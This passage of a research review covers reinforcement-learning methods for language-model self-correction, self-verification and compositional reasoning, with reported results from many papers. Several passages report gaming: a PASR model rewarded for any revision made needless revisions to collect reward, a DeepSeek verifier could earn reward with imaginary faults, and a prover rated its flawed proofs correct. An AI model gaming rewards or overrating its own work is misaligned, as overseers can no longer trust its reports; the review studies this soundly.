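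Each supervised example contained up to three wrong solutions, each followed by a check that rejected it, and then a right one. The wrong solutions came from the model being trained, to reduce the mismatch that Kumar and colleagues had found. Examples for harder problems contained more attempts. The model was trained on the checks and the final solution but not on the wrong solutions.

Ma and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning with one of two rewards. The outcome reward was 1 if the last solution was right and −1 if it was wrong. The process reward scored every solution this way and also scored every check by whether its verdict was correct. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500.

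| Starting model | Before training | After supervised examples | Then process reward | Then outcome reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0% | 81.6% | 83.4% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 51.2% | 61.2% | 65.4% | 64.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.0% | 49.6% | 53.6% | 55.0% |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the supervised stage improved the score by 30.6 points and reinforcement learning added 2.8. Little of the supervised gain can be due to self-correction in particular, because the same base model reached 80.2% after fine-tuning on an equal number of long solutions from another reasoning model. The base model probably already had most of the necessary mathematics and needed examples of how to set it out. For Llama, reinforcement learning contributed more than the supervised stage, adding up to 5.4 points compared with 1.6.

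Ma and colleagues also measured corrections directly in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Both kinds of reinforcement learning raised the share of wrong first answers that the model fixed and lowered the share of right ones that it spoiled, compared with supervised training alone. A reward for the last answer alone therefore strengthened self-correction here, without SCoRe's bonus. The model had already learned to check and retry from the supervised examples, and reinforcement learning amplified that behaviour.

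### PASR: revising in the middle of an answer

Han and colleagues' method, PASR, lets the model revise an earlier part of its chain of thought at any point, in a specially marked passage, and then continue from the revised version. Because there is no separate first answer to compare with, they compared the revised answer's score with the average score of several ordinary answers to the same question. A revised answer earned an extra 1 if it clearly beat that average and lost 1 if it was clearly worse. It lost 0.5 if it was about the same, so needless revision was penalized. A language model scored the answers against a reference, since many of the training questions had no single correct wording.

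Average accuracy on ten tests rose from 55.9% to 61.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 60.9% to 69.1% for Qwen3-8B. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of the same behaviour gave 57.0% and 52.6%, and prompting for it gave 40.2% and 51.4%. In another run, Han and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for revising at all, whether or not the revision helped. It learned to make needless revisions that earned the reward, and its average accuracy was 56.2%, barely above the original 55.9%.

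The evidence that PASR's gains come from correction is weaker. Han and colleagues do not report a run that rewarded accuracy alone, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have produced some of the same improvement. They report that PASR corrected 235 of 267 wrong answers, but those wrong answers came from the untrained model. A question that the trained model got right without making any mistake along the way would still count as a correction.

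## Models trained to judge their own answers

SCoRe and its successors reward a model for producing a better answer. But to correct itself without outside help, a model must first judge that something is wrong, and researchers can reward that judgement separately.

### Rewarding correct verdicts

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three Qwen models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, only to judge their own solutions to mathematics problems. Before each update, the current model attempts every problem in a batch eight times. A program labels each solution right or wrong by comparing its final answer with the known one. The researchers discard malformed and overlong solutions, and all solutions to any problem that the model never got right. From the rest, they choose equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, covering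 many different problems. The model sees a problem with one of these solutions, gives a verdict, and earns a reward if the verdict matches the label. This is RLVR, since the labels come from known answers.

Without the balancing, a model could earn most of the reward while judging nothing. If 90% of its solutions were wrong, it could call them all wrong and be right 90% of the time. In a balanced batch, the same strategy is right only half the time.

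For comparison, they trained the same models the usual way, by rewarding them for solving the problems. A third version alternated between periods of solving and periods of judging. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests and how often the models correctly judged solutions written by another model.

| Model size | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to judge | Solving, after alternating | Judging, before training | Judging, after training to solve | Judging, after training to judge |
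|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained only to judge answers solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and wrote much less. The largest model used an average of 1,152 tokens per problem after training to judge, compared with 4,458 after training to solve.

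Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to judge improves solving, but learning to solve does not improve judging. The second claim holds only for the two smaller models. In the largest, training to solve raised judging accuracy by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from training to judge. The first claim is also less impressive than it sounds, because training to solve did little for the smallest model. On four tests scored by majority vote, that model averaged about 23% both before and after training to solve, and about 25% after training to judge.

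The best way to combine training to solve with training to judge was to alternate them, which raised solving accuracy by 0.9 to 2.5 points over training only to solve. Mixing both rewards in every update lowered the largest model's accuracy to 37.2%. The paper reports that combined training also improved judging.

To test whether better judging leads to repairs, the researchers had GPT-4.1 turn solutions to 1,545 problems into partial solutions containing mistakes, which the models then continued. The model trained to judge recovered clearly more often than the untrained one, while the model trained to solve did only slightly better than the untrained one. This is encouraging because the training never rewarded repairs. But GPT-4.1 had inserted the errors, and Wu and colleagues' models often missed natural errors after learning to recognize inserted ones. Chen and colleagues think the model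 trained to judge writes shorter solutions because it checks its work only when it needs to, but it may simply have had no practice at writing long ones.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to grade proofs

A program can't label a mathematical proof by comparing it with a known answer, so DeepSeek started from human grades for DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes proofs in ordinary language. Mathematical experts scored sampled proofs of contest problems, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fatally flawed one (Shao, Luo et al., *DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025). These scores apply to the whole proof, unlike process rewards, which apply to individual steps.

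DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier, which lists the faults in a proof and gives it a score. The reward is $1-|s'-s|$, where $s$ is the expert's score and $s'$ is the verifier's. But a verifier can get the full reward by correctly giving a bad proof a low score, even if the faults it lists are imaginary. So experts also graded the verifier's analyses, and DeepSeek trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. When DeepSeek multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, the average quality of the analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. Because the same model supplied part of the reward and measured the improvement, part of the rise may reflect the verifier learning to get higher grades without writing better analyses.

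The prover, the model that writes the proofs, could improve a proof when it received the verifier's criticism. But when it had to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. It could fix at least some errors, then, but was poor at recognizing them in its own work. DeepSeek therefore had the prover follow each proof with an assessment in the verifier's format, and rewarded both parts:

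$$R = R_{\text{format}}\times\big(0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m\big).$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the prover's own score for it, and $m$ is the meta-verification grade for the written assessment. $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response has the required format and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the prover writes a proof with a fatal error, so $s=0$. If it describes the error accurately ($m=1$) and scores the proof 0, it receives a reward of $0.24\times1\times1=0.24$. If it defends the proof and scores it 1, then $1-|1-0|=0$, so it receives no reward, however persuasive the defence is.

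| Proof | Prover's assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---:|
| Fatal error ($s=0$) | Admits it accurately ($s'=0$, $m=1$) | 0.24 |
| Fatal error ($s=0$) | Claims full marks ($s'=1$) | 0 |
| Minor gap ($s=0.5$) | Admits it accurately ($s'=0.5$, $m=1$) | 0.62 |
| Minor gap ($s=0.5$) | Claims full marks with a worthless analysis ($s'=1$, $m=0$) | 0.38 |
| Correct ($s=1$) | Recognizes this accurately ($s'=1$, $m=1$) | 1 |

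The prover earns a reward of at most 0.24 for admitting a fatal error, but repairing the error before submitting the proof raises the reward to 1. It therefore gains nothing by making mistakes just to report them. SCoRe's two-attempt bonus had to avoid a similar loophole. The assessment term should also help on problems so hard that every sampled proof fails. GRPO would otherwise provide no learning signal on these problems, but responses that assess their proofs honestly still score higher than the others.

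R1-Zero developed this behaviour unprompted, but the prover was told to do it. Its prompt contains the marking criteria, an instruction to find and fix as many problems as possible, and a warning that cheating will be penalized.

DeepSeek's method counts as RLHF, although the judges were experts marking correctness rather than people choosing the answer they preferred. It is probably the best case for human feedback as a source of self-correction. But the human contribution shrank during training, and automatic labels replaced human ones entirely in the last two rounds. To produce these labels, DeepSeek ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used meta-verification to confirm the faults it reported.

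### Refinement over many rounds

Shao and colleagues tested self-correction on 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship for high-school students. The prover wrote a proof and assessed it, then revised the proof with both texts as input. It stopped when it gave itself full marks or reached a limit on attempts. Any correction was intrinsic because the prover received no outside feedback. The researchers ran this process 32 times per problem. The table shows approximate scores, from 0 to 1, taken from a chart in *DeepSeekMath-V2*.

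| Proofs scored | One attempt | Up to eight attempts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average of all 32 runs | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| The run that the prover rated highest | 0.26 | 0.42 |

The prover's ratings of its own work were informative, since choosing a run by its rating gave a better score than the average expected from choosing at random. Refinement also seems to do more than provide extra tries, because a single run of up to eight attempts scored about as well as the attempt the prover rated highest out of 32 separate first attempts.

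DeepSeek's own verifier produced the scores in this test, and DeepSeek had built the prover from a version of that verifier, so the two may overlook the same errors. The results also don't include how many good proofs the revisions spoiled.

For the competition problems, DeepSeek used a much larger search, and human experts graded the results. The model wrote 64 proofs for each problem and analysed each proof 64 times. It then used the criticisms to revise the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, and four at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with a best human score of 90.

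The ability to notice faults is evidently separate from the ability to repair them. Before the self-assessment training, the model could repair faults that it failed to notice. After it, when the model did not solve a problem completely, it could typically identify the real faults in its proof but could not fix them.

### How much is extra computation

DeepSeek does not report a run without the self-assessment reward or one without human grades, so evidence of what each contributed has to come from other projects.

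Repeated checking and revision can greatly improve a model's results without further training. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) prompted existing models to solve a problem, list the faults in the solution, and revise it until it passed five checks in a row. With this procedure, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, the same number as DeepSeekMath-V2. When the models instead picked the best of 32 separate attempts, they scored only 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%, respectively. The models' developers have not disclosed how they trained them, and may have rewarded self-assessment too.

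NVIDIA came closer to testing DeepSeek's reward. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) largely copied the reward but removed the self-assessment term, so it depended only on the proof. Their system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold medal threshold, so the self-assessment reward isn't necessary for this level of performance. But the system also used a second model trained on about 236,000 examples of verification and 68,000 of refinement, so it may have learned by imitation what the self-assessment reward would have taught.

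Training for proofs alone made NVIDIA's model a stricter judge, but not clearly a better one. When eight judgements had to be unanimous, it accepted 12% of wrong proofs, compared with 32% before training, but it also rejected 64% of correct ones, compared with 23%. (Most of the proofs in this test were ones that a panel including the trained model had already declined to accept, which probably exaggerates how strict it was.)

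Moshkov and colleagues also compared refinement with plain sampling. On 30 difficult problems, the model trained with reinforcement learning produced accepted proofs for 7 after 128 first attempts. One round of 128 revisions raised this to 12, and further rounds raised it to 23. In a separate test with a looser standard for acceptance, doubling the number of first attempts raised the total only from 13 to 14. This is strong evidence that criticism and revision use computation better than repeated sampling, at least on problems this hard.

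### Whether the graders have to be human

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write proofs without any human grading in the reward. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and a smaller model applied it. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on one set of proof problems from 33.3% to 44.9%, but its score on another, IMO-ProofBench, barely changed (39.5% to 40.0%). Models can evidently take over the grading, but this model had first learned from 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, so it may have benefited indirectly from the experts who helped train that system.

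In the same project, running the finished model with DeepSeek's procedure for checking and revising proofs raised its IMO-ProofBench score from 40.0% to 54.0% but used 17 times as many tokens. An evaluator who read some of the proofs found that the procedure mainly helped when the first version had serious but fixable mistakes.

Automatic grading has limits even in mathematics, where people largely agree on what counts as correct. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, had two experts mark 48 olympiad solutions containing planted errors. The experts gave the same mark out of 7 in 58% of cases and marks within one point in 85%. None of the 20 models tested matched the experts' marks as well as the experts matched each other's.

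Model graders can also be too generous. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that one such grader gave DeepSeekMath-V2 an average score of 73.8 on the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench, while human experts gave it 61.9. At the 2026 IMO, NVIDIA's verifier and a separate jury of models both estimated that the company's system had earned about 32 points, two more than the official graders awarded. Both gave too much credit to the same two proofs. More rounds of checking are unlikely to catch an error that all the judges make.

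Self-assessment is harder still to train on tasks such as essays, where people disagree about what makes an answer good. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has since extended DeepSeek's general idea to tasks that a program can't check. The model grades its own outputs using written criteria, and learns to judge and to answer at the same time. DeepSeek reports that this works better than conventional reward models and needs few human annotations. This is evidence that a model's own judgements can serve as a training reward outside mathematics, but it doesn't show that the model gets better at finding and fixing its mistakes there. The method also depends on somebody's choice of criteria, and if people disagree about those, a model could earn the full reward for honest self-assessment just by predicting how one grader would score its work.

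## Tests of whether models learn to combine smaller steps

Most of the evidence on decomposition so far concerns what models write about their work, such as the "Step 1" headings in *Ring-Zero* and the subgoals that Llama named less often as it learned Countdown. Researchers can test decomposition more directly by looking at how a solution is built or by comparing how well a model solves whole problems with how well it solves their parts.

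### Planning phrases

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, tried to measure planning from a model's wording. They split the tokens of a solution into planning tokens, which steer the solution ("let's try a different approach"), and execution tokens, which are all the rest, including calculations and substitutions. To find planning phrases automatically, they collected phrases of three to five words from correct solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. Every token in these phrases counts as a planning token.

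Wang and colleagues applied this method to the training runs of eight models. In several runs, the model first became more certain of its execution tokens. Its planning phrases then became more varied, while accuracy rose and answers got longer. They conclude that reinforcement learning first makes basic skills reliable and then improves planning, which they consider the main source of later gains.

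The phrase list is weak evidence for this. The method selects phrases for being common, and many of them have nothing to do with planning. The published list includes "so", "but", "now" and "thus", which occur in almost any written mathematics, as well as "## step" and "step by step". It also includes "wait" and "let me verify", so a model that merely reflected more would appear to plan more. The curves barely changed when the researchers removed a random 30% of the phrases, so the result doesn't depend on a few particular phrases. However, the remaining 70% have the same weakness.

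Their error analysis comes closer to testing planning. GPT-4o sorted wrong answers by cause, and planning and strategy errors fell more than other errors, such as miscalculations. However, the planning category included any flawed logic, and the trend depends on GPT-4o's labels alone. Kou and colleagues found that labels from a single judge model can even reverse a trend.

Wang and colleagues also changed GRPO to give planning tokens more credit. If an answer has an advantage of $A$, each planning token in it gets $A+0.2|A|$, so an advantage of 1 for a right answer becomes 1.2, and −1 for a wrong answer becomes −0.8. With this change, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model scored 31.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 24.9% for ordinary GRPO. Results for a Llama model were mixed. The gains for Qwen are substantial, but the researchers did not test the same bonus on other common words, so it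 isn't clear that planning caused the improvement. The bonus also makes planning phrases more common whether or not they help. A phrase that occurs equally often in right and wrong answers gets 1.2 half the time and −0.8 the other half, so training favours it on balance.

### Countdown solutions as trees

In Countdown, the solution itself has a structure that researchers can examine without relying on the model's commentary. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, treated each solution as a tree. For example, one way to make 24 from 8, 8, 3 and 3 is

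$$8/(3-8/3)=24.$$

The division at the top of the tree has 8 on its left and $3-8/3$ on its right. Someone who decides to divide 8 by something must then solve a smaller Countdown puzzle, making 1/3 from 3, 8 and 3. Replacing the numbers with letters gives the pattern A/(B−C/D). Park and colleagues counted 18 patterns for three numbers and 96 for four, after merging equivalent formulas.

The usual method of generating puzzles favours addition. A random generator can produce A+B+C+D in 120 ways but A/(B−C/D) in only one, so a model can score well on these puzzles without learning the harder patterns. Park and colleagues therefore chose a pattern first and looked for numbers to fit it, which gave most patterns equal weight.

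Studies often group together two distinct abilities. Length generalization is the ability to solve larger problems than those in training. Compositional generalization is the ability to solve problems of a familiar size by combining known operations in a pattern that was absent from training.

To test length generalization, they trained Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three or four numbers, using GRPO with a reward for correct answers and formatting. The table gives the range across the three sizes.

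| Numbers in the puzzle | Pass@32 before training | Pass@32 after training | Average accuracy after training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three | 42–88% | 100% | 99–100% |
| Four | 0–36% | 94–98% | 81–86% |
| Five (not in training) | 2–8% | 68–75% | 36–46% |
| Six (not in training) | 0–2% | 41–45% | 10–18% |

The models learned something that carried over to larger puzzles, but they were far from reliable on them. These figures come only from successful runs, as the researchers discarded unstable ones. The two smaller models often earned only the formatting reward and stopped reasoning. When the researchers trained the smallest model only on three-number puzzles, it never got past this stage in three attempts.

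To test compositional generalization, the researchers withheld from training every puzzle built on A/B+C or on any of 14 related four-number patterns, such as A/(B+C)+D. The base model could already write these patterns but rarely used them where they fitted. In 10,240 responses to puzzles built on A/B+C, it used the pattern correctly 127 times. After training on the other patterns, it did so 5,631 times. The share of its uses that were on puzzles built on other patterns, where A/B+C didn't fit, fell from about 90% to about 1%.

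So the base model already had the pattern, and training on other puzzles taught the model when to use it. This is better evidence of combining steps than a higher score on familiar puzzles would be. But the improvement was uneven. For five of the 14 related patterns, the trained model still produced fewer than 300 correct uses in 10,240 responses, although it may have solved some of those puzzles in other ways. Some of the remaining training puzzles may also have had a second solution that used a withheld pattern, so training could occasionally have rewarded that pattern.

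### Which structures models learn first

The models learned balanced trees first, then left-heavy trees, such as (A/B−C)/D, and finally right-heavy trees, such as A/(B−C/D). In a balanced four-number tree, such as (A+B)/(C+D), each side of the main operation combines two numbers. Park and colleagues suggest that right-heavy trees are hard because a model writes from left to right, so it has to commit to dividing A by something before it has written the difficult part. The table shows how often the models' answers were right when they used four-number patterns with division as the main operation.

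| Shape of the solution | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Balanced | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Left-heavy | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Right-heavy | 61% | 76% | 80% |

Balanced trees remained easiest for models of every size, but the gap between left-heavy and right-heavy trees was large only in the smallest model. The largest model did slightly better on right-heavy trees than on left-heavy ones when the main operation was subtraction.

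To test their explanation, the researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter model to write operations before numbers, as in div(8, sub(3, div(8, 3))). The model then had to choose the main operation before writing either side, so left-heavy trees should lose their advantage. The gap between left-heavy and right-heavy trees mostly disappeared, but balanced trees were still easier.

They also fine-tuned the smallest model on correct solutions, and it learned the four-number patterns in the opposite order, with right-heavy ones first. The order therefore depends on the training method as well as on the puzzle. But this was a single run, and the model mastered so few patterns that the researchers had to count a pattern as learned at 50% correct instead of 80%. On five-number puzzles, the fine-tuned model reached a pass@32 of 33%, compared with 68% after reinforcement learning. The comparison isn't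 fair, because the fine-tuning examples contained only the finished formula and did not show how to find it. The model did much worse when the examples included random failed attempts.

Besides Countdown, Park and colleagues studied proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check each step. Some Lean commands split a goal into two, for instance to prove both directions of "A if and only if B". They counted the steps in each half of such proofs written by Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model trained with supervised examples and then reinforcement learning.

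| Proofs | Balanced | Left-heavy | Right-heavy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Supervised training examples | 51% | 14% | 35% |
| Trained model, same kind of problem | 56% | 16% | 29% |
| Trained model, new kind of problem | 68% | 19% | 13% |

The shift away from right-heavy proofs matches the Countdown results, but this evidence is only suggestive. The model's developers did not release the version from before reinforcement learning, so the researchers had to use that version's training examples instead. The supervised stage may have caused some of the shift.

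A more basic limit of the tree analysis as evidence of decomposition is that a correct formula has the same tree whether the model planned it or found it by trial and error. The trained models were not guessing blindly, since five numbers allow up to about 67,000 different formulas, and the base models' near-random guesses solved at most 8% of puzzles in 32 tries. But the trained models might also have improved by getting better at recognizing which combinations come close to the target, without deliberately dividing the problem into parts.

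### Training on parts or on whole problems

Another approach is to train one model on the parts and another on whole problems, then give both the same test. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, used 24 functions that transform text strings. A chain applies several functions in turn. For example, a function that reverses a word followed by one that repeats it would turn "cat" into "tactac". The chains varied in which earlier results each step used. A third step might need only the first step's result, or the results of both earlier steps.

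In the main experiment, the model trained only on chains of three operations, first with supervised examples and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded the final string. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on single operations by 43.7 points over the supervised stage alone, although the model had never practised them separately. It raised accuracy on unseen chains of two to eight operations by an average of 40.3 points, but the gains were much smaller on chains that had appeared in training. These comparisons do not show what additional supervised training would have achieved.

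To compare parts with wholes, Kong and colleagues started from the same fine-tuned model and ran 300 updates of reinforcement learning on either single operations or chains of three. They then tested both versions on unseen chains of four:

| Reinforcement learning | Accuracy on chains of four | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 4.8% | – |
| On single operations | 14.8% | +10.0 |
| On chains of three | 42.6% | +37.8 |

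If the four steps succeed independently, a model needs to get each step right about 81% of the time to complete 42.6% of the chains, and about 62% of the time to complete 14.8%. Yet Kong and colleagues report that training on chains gives about the same accuracy on single operations as training on those operations directly. The model trained on chains was therefore better at combining the operations rather than at performing each one.

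In a further test, the researchers removed eight of the 24 functions from reinforcement learning, then added them back alone or in chains. Practice on the functions alone did not carry over well to longer chains, but practice on chains that contained them restored most of the lost accuracy. Leaving four of the functions out of the supervised examples also lowered accuracy on unseen chains of three after reinforcement learning, from 55% to 36%, even though reinforcement learning covered every function.

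He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same asymmetry with data structures, which programs use to store information. A single-operation task might ask the model to insert 4 at position 2 in the list [1, 2, 3], which gives [1, 2, 4, 3] because positions count from 0. A composed task adds more operations, such as deleting the item at position 0, which gives [2, 4, 3], and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

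The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on either single operations or composed tasks for the same number of updates, using problems of length 5 to 10, and tested it on lengths up to 30. Training on single operations usually improved single operations but did little for composed tasks, while training on composed tasks improved both. The gap between the two kinds of training was small when a task repeated one operation, wider when it mixed insertions with deletions, and widest when the model had to work on separate branches and then merge the results. On the branching problems, the model trained on single operations was almost perfect at each operation, but its accuracy on whole tasks quickly fell to nearly zero as they got longer. The model trained on composed tasks did much better, although its accuracy also dropped sharply. Two models from other families showed the same asymmetry in tests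 that mixed insertions with deletions.

Part of the reason is that errors accumulate. If a model gets each operation wrong 2% of the time, independently, it will make at least one mistake in about 45% of 30-step tasks. He and colleagues also prove a more general bound:

$$\text{failure rate on whole tasks}\;\le\; C\times\text{error rate on single operations}.$$

The factor $C$ grows with the number of steps. It also grows when whole tasks create situations that are rare in single-operation training, such as an insertion into a list that several earlier operations have changed. If some of these situations never occur in that training, such as two branches merging, even perfect accuracy on single operations guarantees nothing about accuracy on whole tasks. Transfer from whole tasks to single operations is easier. If a mistake in the first operation always ruins the final answer, a model that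 completes most whole tasks must also get most first operations right.

The model trained on composed tasks also got more practice per update, because each composed task contains several operations. This extra practice is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the two models were about equally accurate on single operations in most tests.

*OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar failure in mathematics. Reinforcement learning on two separate skills often brought accuracy on each above 69%, but in almost all cases the models failed on problems that required both. Together, these studies are fairly strong evidence that practice on combined problems reliably teaches a model to combine skills, while learning the skills separately does not.

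### Whether reinforcement learning can teach combining from scratch

If models need practice on whole problems, the next question is whether reinforcement learning can give them their first experience of combining steps or can only build on earlier examples. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, make the strongest claim that it can provide that first experience. They created the string-transformation task that Kong and colleagues later used, and they conclude that models gain new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones. They also report that a model that learned to compose functions in one task could solve composed problems in a second task without reinforcement learning on those problems, provided it already knew the second task's basic operations. Ordinary next-token training on the same data, they report, produced neither result.

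*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* supports this with a model whose pretraining data the researchers knew completely. They pretrained it on basic rules for rewriting symbols and then rewarded only correct final answers. The model learned to solve problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more samples. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful answers improved it at first, but the gains then stopped.

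Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found the opposite. They first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on supervised examples of arithmetic in an unfamiliar number system, where symbols such as "e4" replace the digits and every result is a remainder after division by 11. They then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems. Accuracy improved substantially if the supervised examples had included chains of two, but otherwise did not improve at all, even though the model could solve the individual problems.

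Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge the conflict with Yuan and colleagues' findings but do not resolve it. One possible explanation is that, without examples of chains of two, the model almost never completed a chain of three, so GRPO had no correct answers to reinforce. If so, starting reinforcement learning on easier chains might have worked without any supervised examples of chains, but the experiment did not test this.

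The same project shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model to choose between methods it already knows. In some problems, the model had to find the result of a series of operations, and in others it had to find the starting number from the result. A model can reason forward from the start or backward from the result, and each method suits one type of problem. After supervised training on both methods, the model used them at random and solved 47.0% of problems with six to nine steps. Reinforcement learning raised this to 95.7%, mostly by teaching the model to match the method to the problem. A model that had learned only forward reasoning barely improved, from 57.0% to 58.3%. Choosing a method is an important part of planning, but reinforcement learning did not create a new method here.

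### Chained mathematics problems

Most of these experiments used small models and artificial tasks. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on mathematics problems with models of 4 to 30 billion parameters. They made harder problems by chaining existing ones, so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. In one example, the first problem is to find the sum of the values of $n$ for which $|2n-7|=3$. These are 2 and 5, so the answer, called X, is 7. Y is then defined as 6 less than X, which makes it 1, and it replaces the number 1 in a second problem, which is to simplify an algebraic expression. The reward depends only on the final answer.

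Such a reward can check an intermediate result without a process reward model. A wrong X gives a wrong Y, which almost always makes the final answer wrong. Only 0.43% of the solutions that Xu and colleagues analysed reached the right final answer after a wrong answer to the first problem. The models also got better at the first problem during training, though no reward applied to it directly.

To find out what caused the improvement, the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model on different versions of the data. The table below shows its average accuracy on six tests of mathematics and other subjects. The versions in the first, second and last rows each contained about 12,000 problems.

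| Training problems | Average accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Original problems | 28.1% |
| Pairs placed side by side, without a link | 24.8% |
| Chained pairs, with the first answer supplied | 28.0% |
| Chained pairs | 30.3% |

Putting two problems in one prompt made the results worse, and supplying the first answer removed the benefit. These results are good evidence that the model gained from having to work out a result and then use it. The gain of 2.2 points over the original problems is modest, but it appeared on ordinary tests without chained problems.

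On chains of three problems, which were longer than any in training, the differences were much larger. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% after training on chained pairs, compared with 40.3% after training on the original problems. The 30-billion-parameter model scored 78.4% and 58.5%, respectively. Some of this improvement may come from familiarity with the format, and some from higher accuracy on the individual problems. If the three problems in a chain are equally hard and independent, raising accuracy on each from about 84% to 92% would account for the larger model's entire gain. That is plausible, since chained training with a larger set of problems raised the same model's score on the 2024 AIME by 21 points. The smaller model would need to improve from about 74% to 89% on each problem, but its AIME score rose by only 7 points, so it more likely also got better at combining problems.

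Xu and colleagues also compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a version that had received further reinforcement learning on ordinary problems. The second model did 2.3 points better on a set of single problems and 6.6 points better on chained pairs. Under the same assumptions, an improvement of 2.3 points on each part would raise accuracy on pairs by less than 5 points. The rest of the gain suggests that ordinary training slightly improved the model's ability to combine steps, although a difference this small could be noise. Such an improvement would not contradict the results from Kong and colleagues or He and colleagues, because an ordinary mathematics problem already has several steps that depend on one another.

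### How far the results carry

Artificial tasks let researchers control which steps and combinations a model has practised, which is nearly impossible with ordinary text, but this control also limits what the failures imply about larger models. Krishnamurthy and colleagues could leave chained problems out of their supervised examples, whereas a large model's pretraining data contains many worked solutions with several steps. Such a model is likely to have some experience of combining steps before reinforcement learning starts, so their negative result probably matters less for it.

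The advantage of practising on whole problems has held up better outside artificial tasks. Besides the results on chained mathematics, He and colleagues found it in a pilot study of tool use, where a model turns a request into calls to computer functions. Training on requests that needed one call did not transfer well to requests that needed several, but training on those that needed several worked for both. None of these studies tested models close to the most capable current ones.

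Nearly all of these tests also gave the model the steps. The string chains, data-structure tasks and chained mathematics problems list their parts in order, so the model has to carry out the steps and pass results between them, but not decide what the steps should be. Countdown does require that decision, but the researchers examined the finished formula instead of the search that produced it. The evidence that models learn to combine parts is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they learn to find a useful way to divide a problem.

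## Models trained to split a task into parts

Some systems divide the task in a separate step with its own output. This makes it easier to see who or what chose the parts and whether the reward depended on that choice.

### OpenAI's book summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI combined human feedback with decomposition to train GPT-3 to summarize whole books, mostly novels. Judging a summary required first reading the book, which took contractors more than 12 hours on average, so the researchers divided the work into pieces that a contractor could judge in a few minutes.

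A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, and the model summarizes each one. The program then joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, the model summarizes the result, and the process repeats until one summary remains. An average book yields about 200 passages and 20 summaries at the next level. In the example from Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, the 25,433 words of *Romeo and Juliet* become 72 summaries totalling 5,809 words, then seven summaries totalling 692 words, and then one summary of 116 words.

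Training began with supervised fine-tuning on summaries written by contractors, followed by ordinary RLHF. The contractors compared the model's summaries, judging each only against the text the model had received. Above the first level, that text consisted of other summaries. No reward passed between levels, so if a passage summary left out a clue that mattered 200 pages later, the harm to the final summary did not lower the passage summary's reward.

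Human feedback taught Wu and colleagues' model to summarize passages and combine summaries, but not where to divide the book. They describe a general scheme in which a model could also learn to choose the subtasks, but they call the method they used "fixed (not learned)". In its announcement, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), OpenAI likewise writes, "we procedurally break up a difficult task into easier ones".

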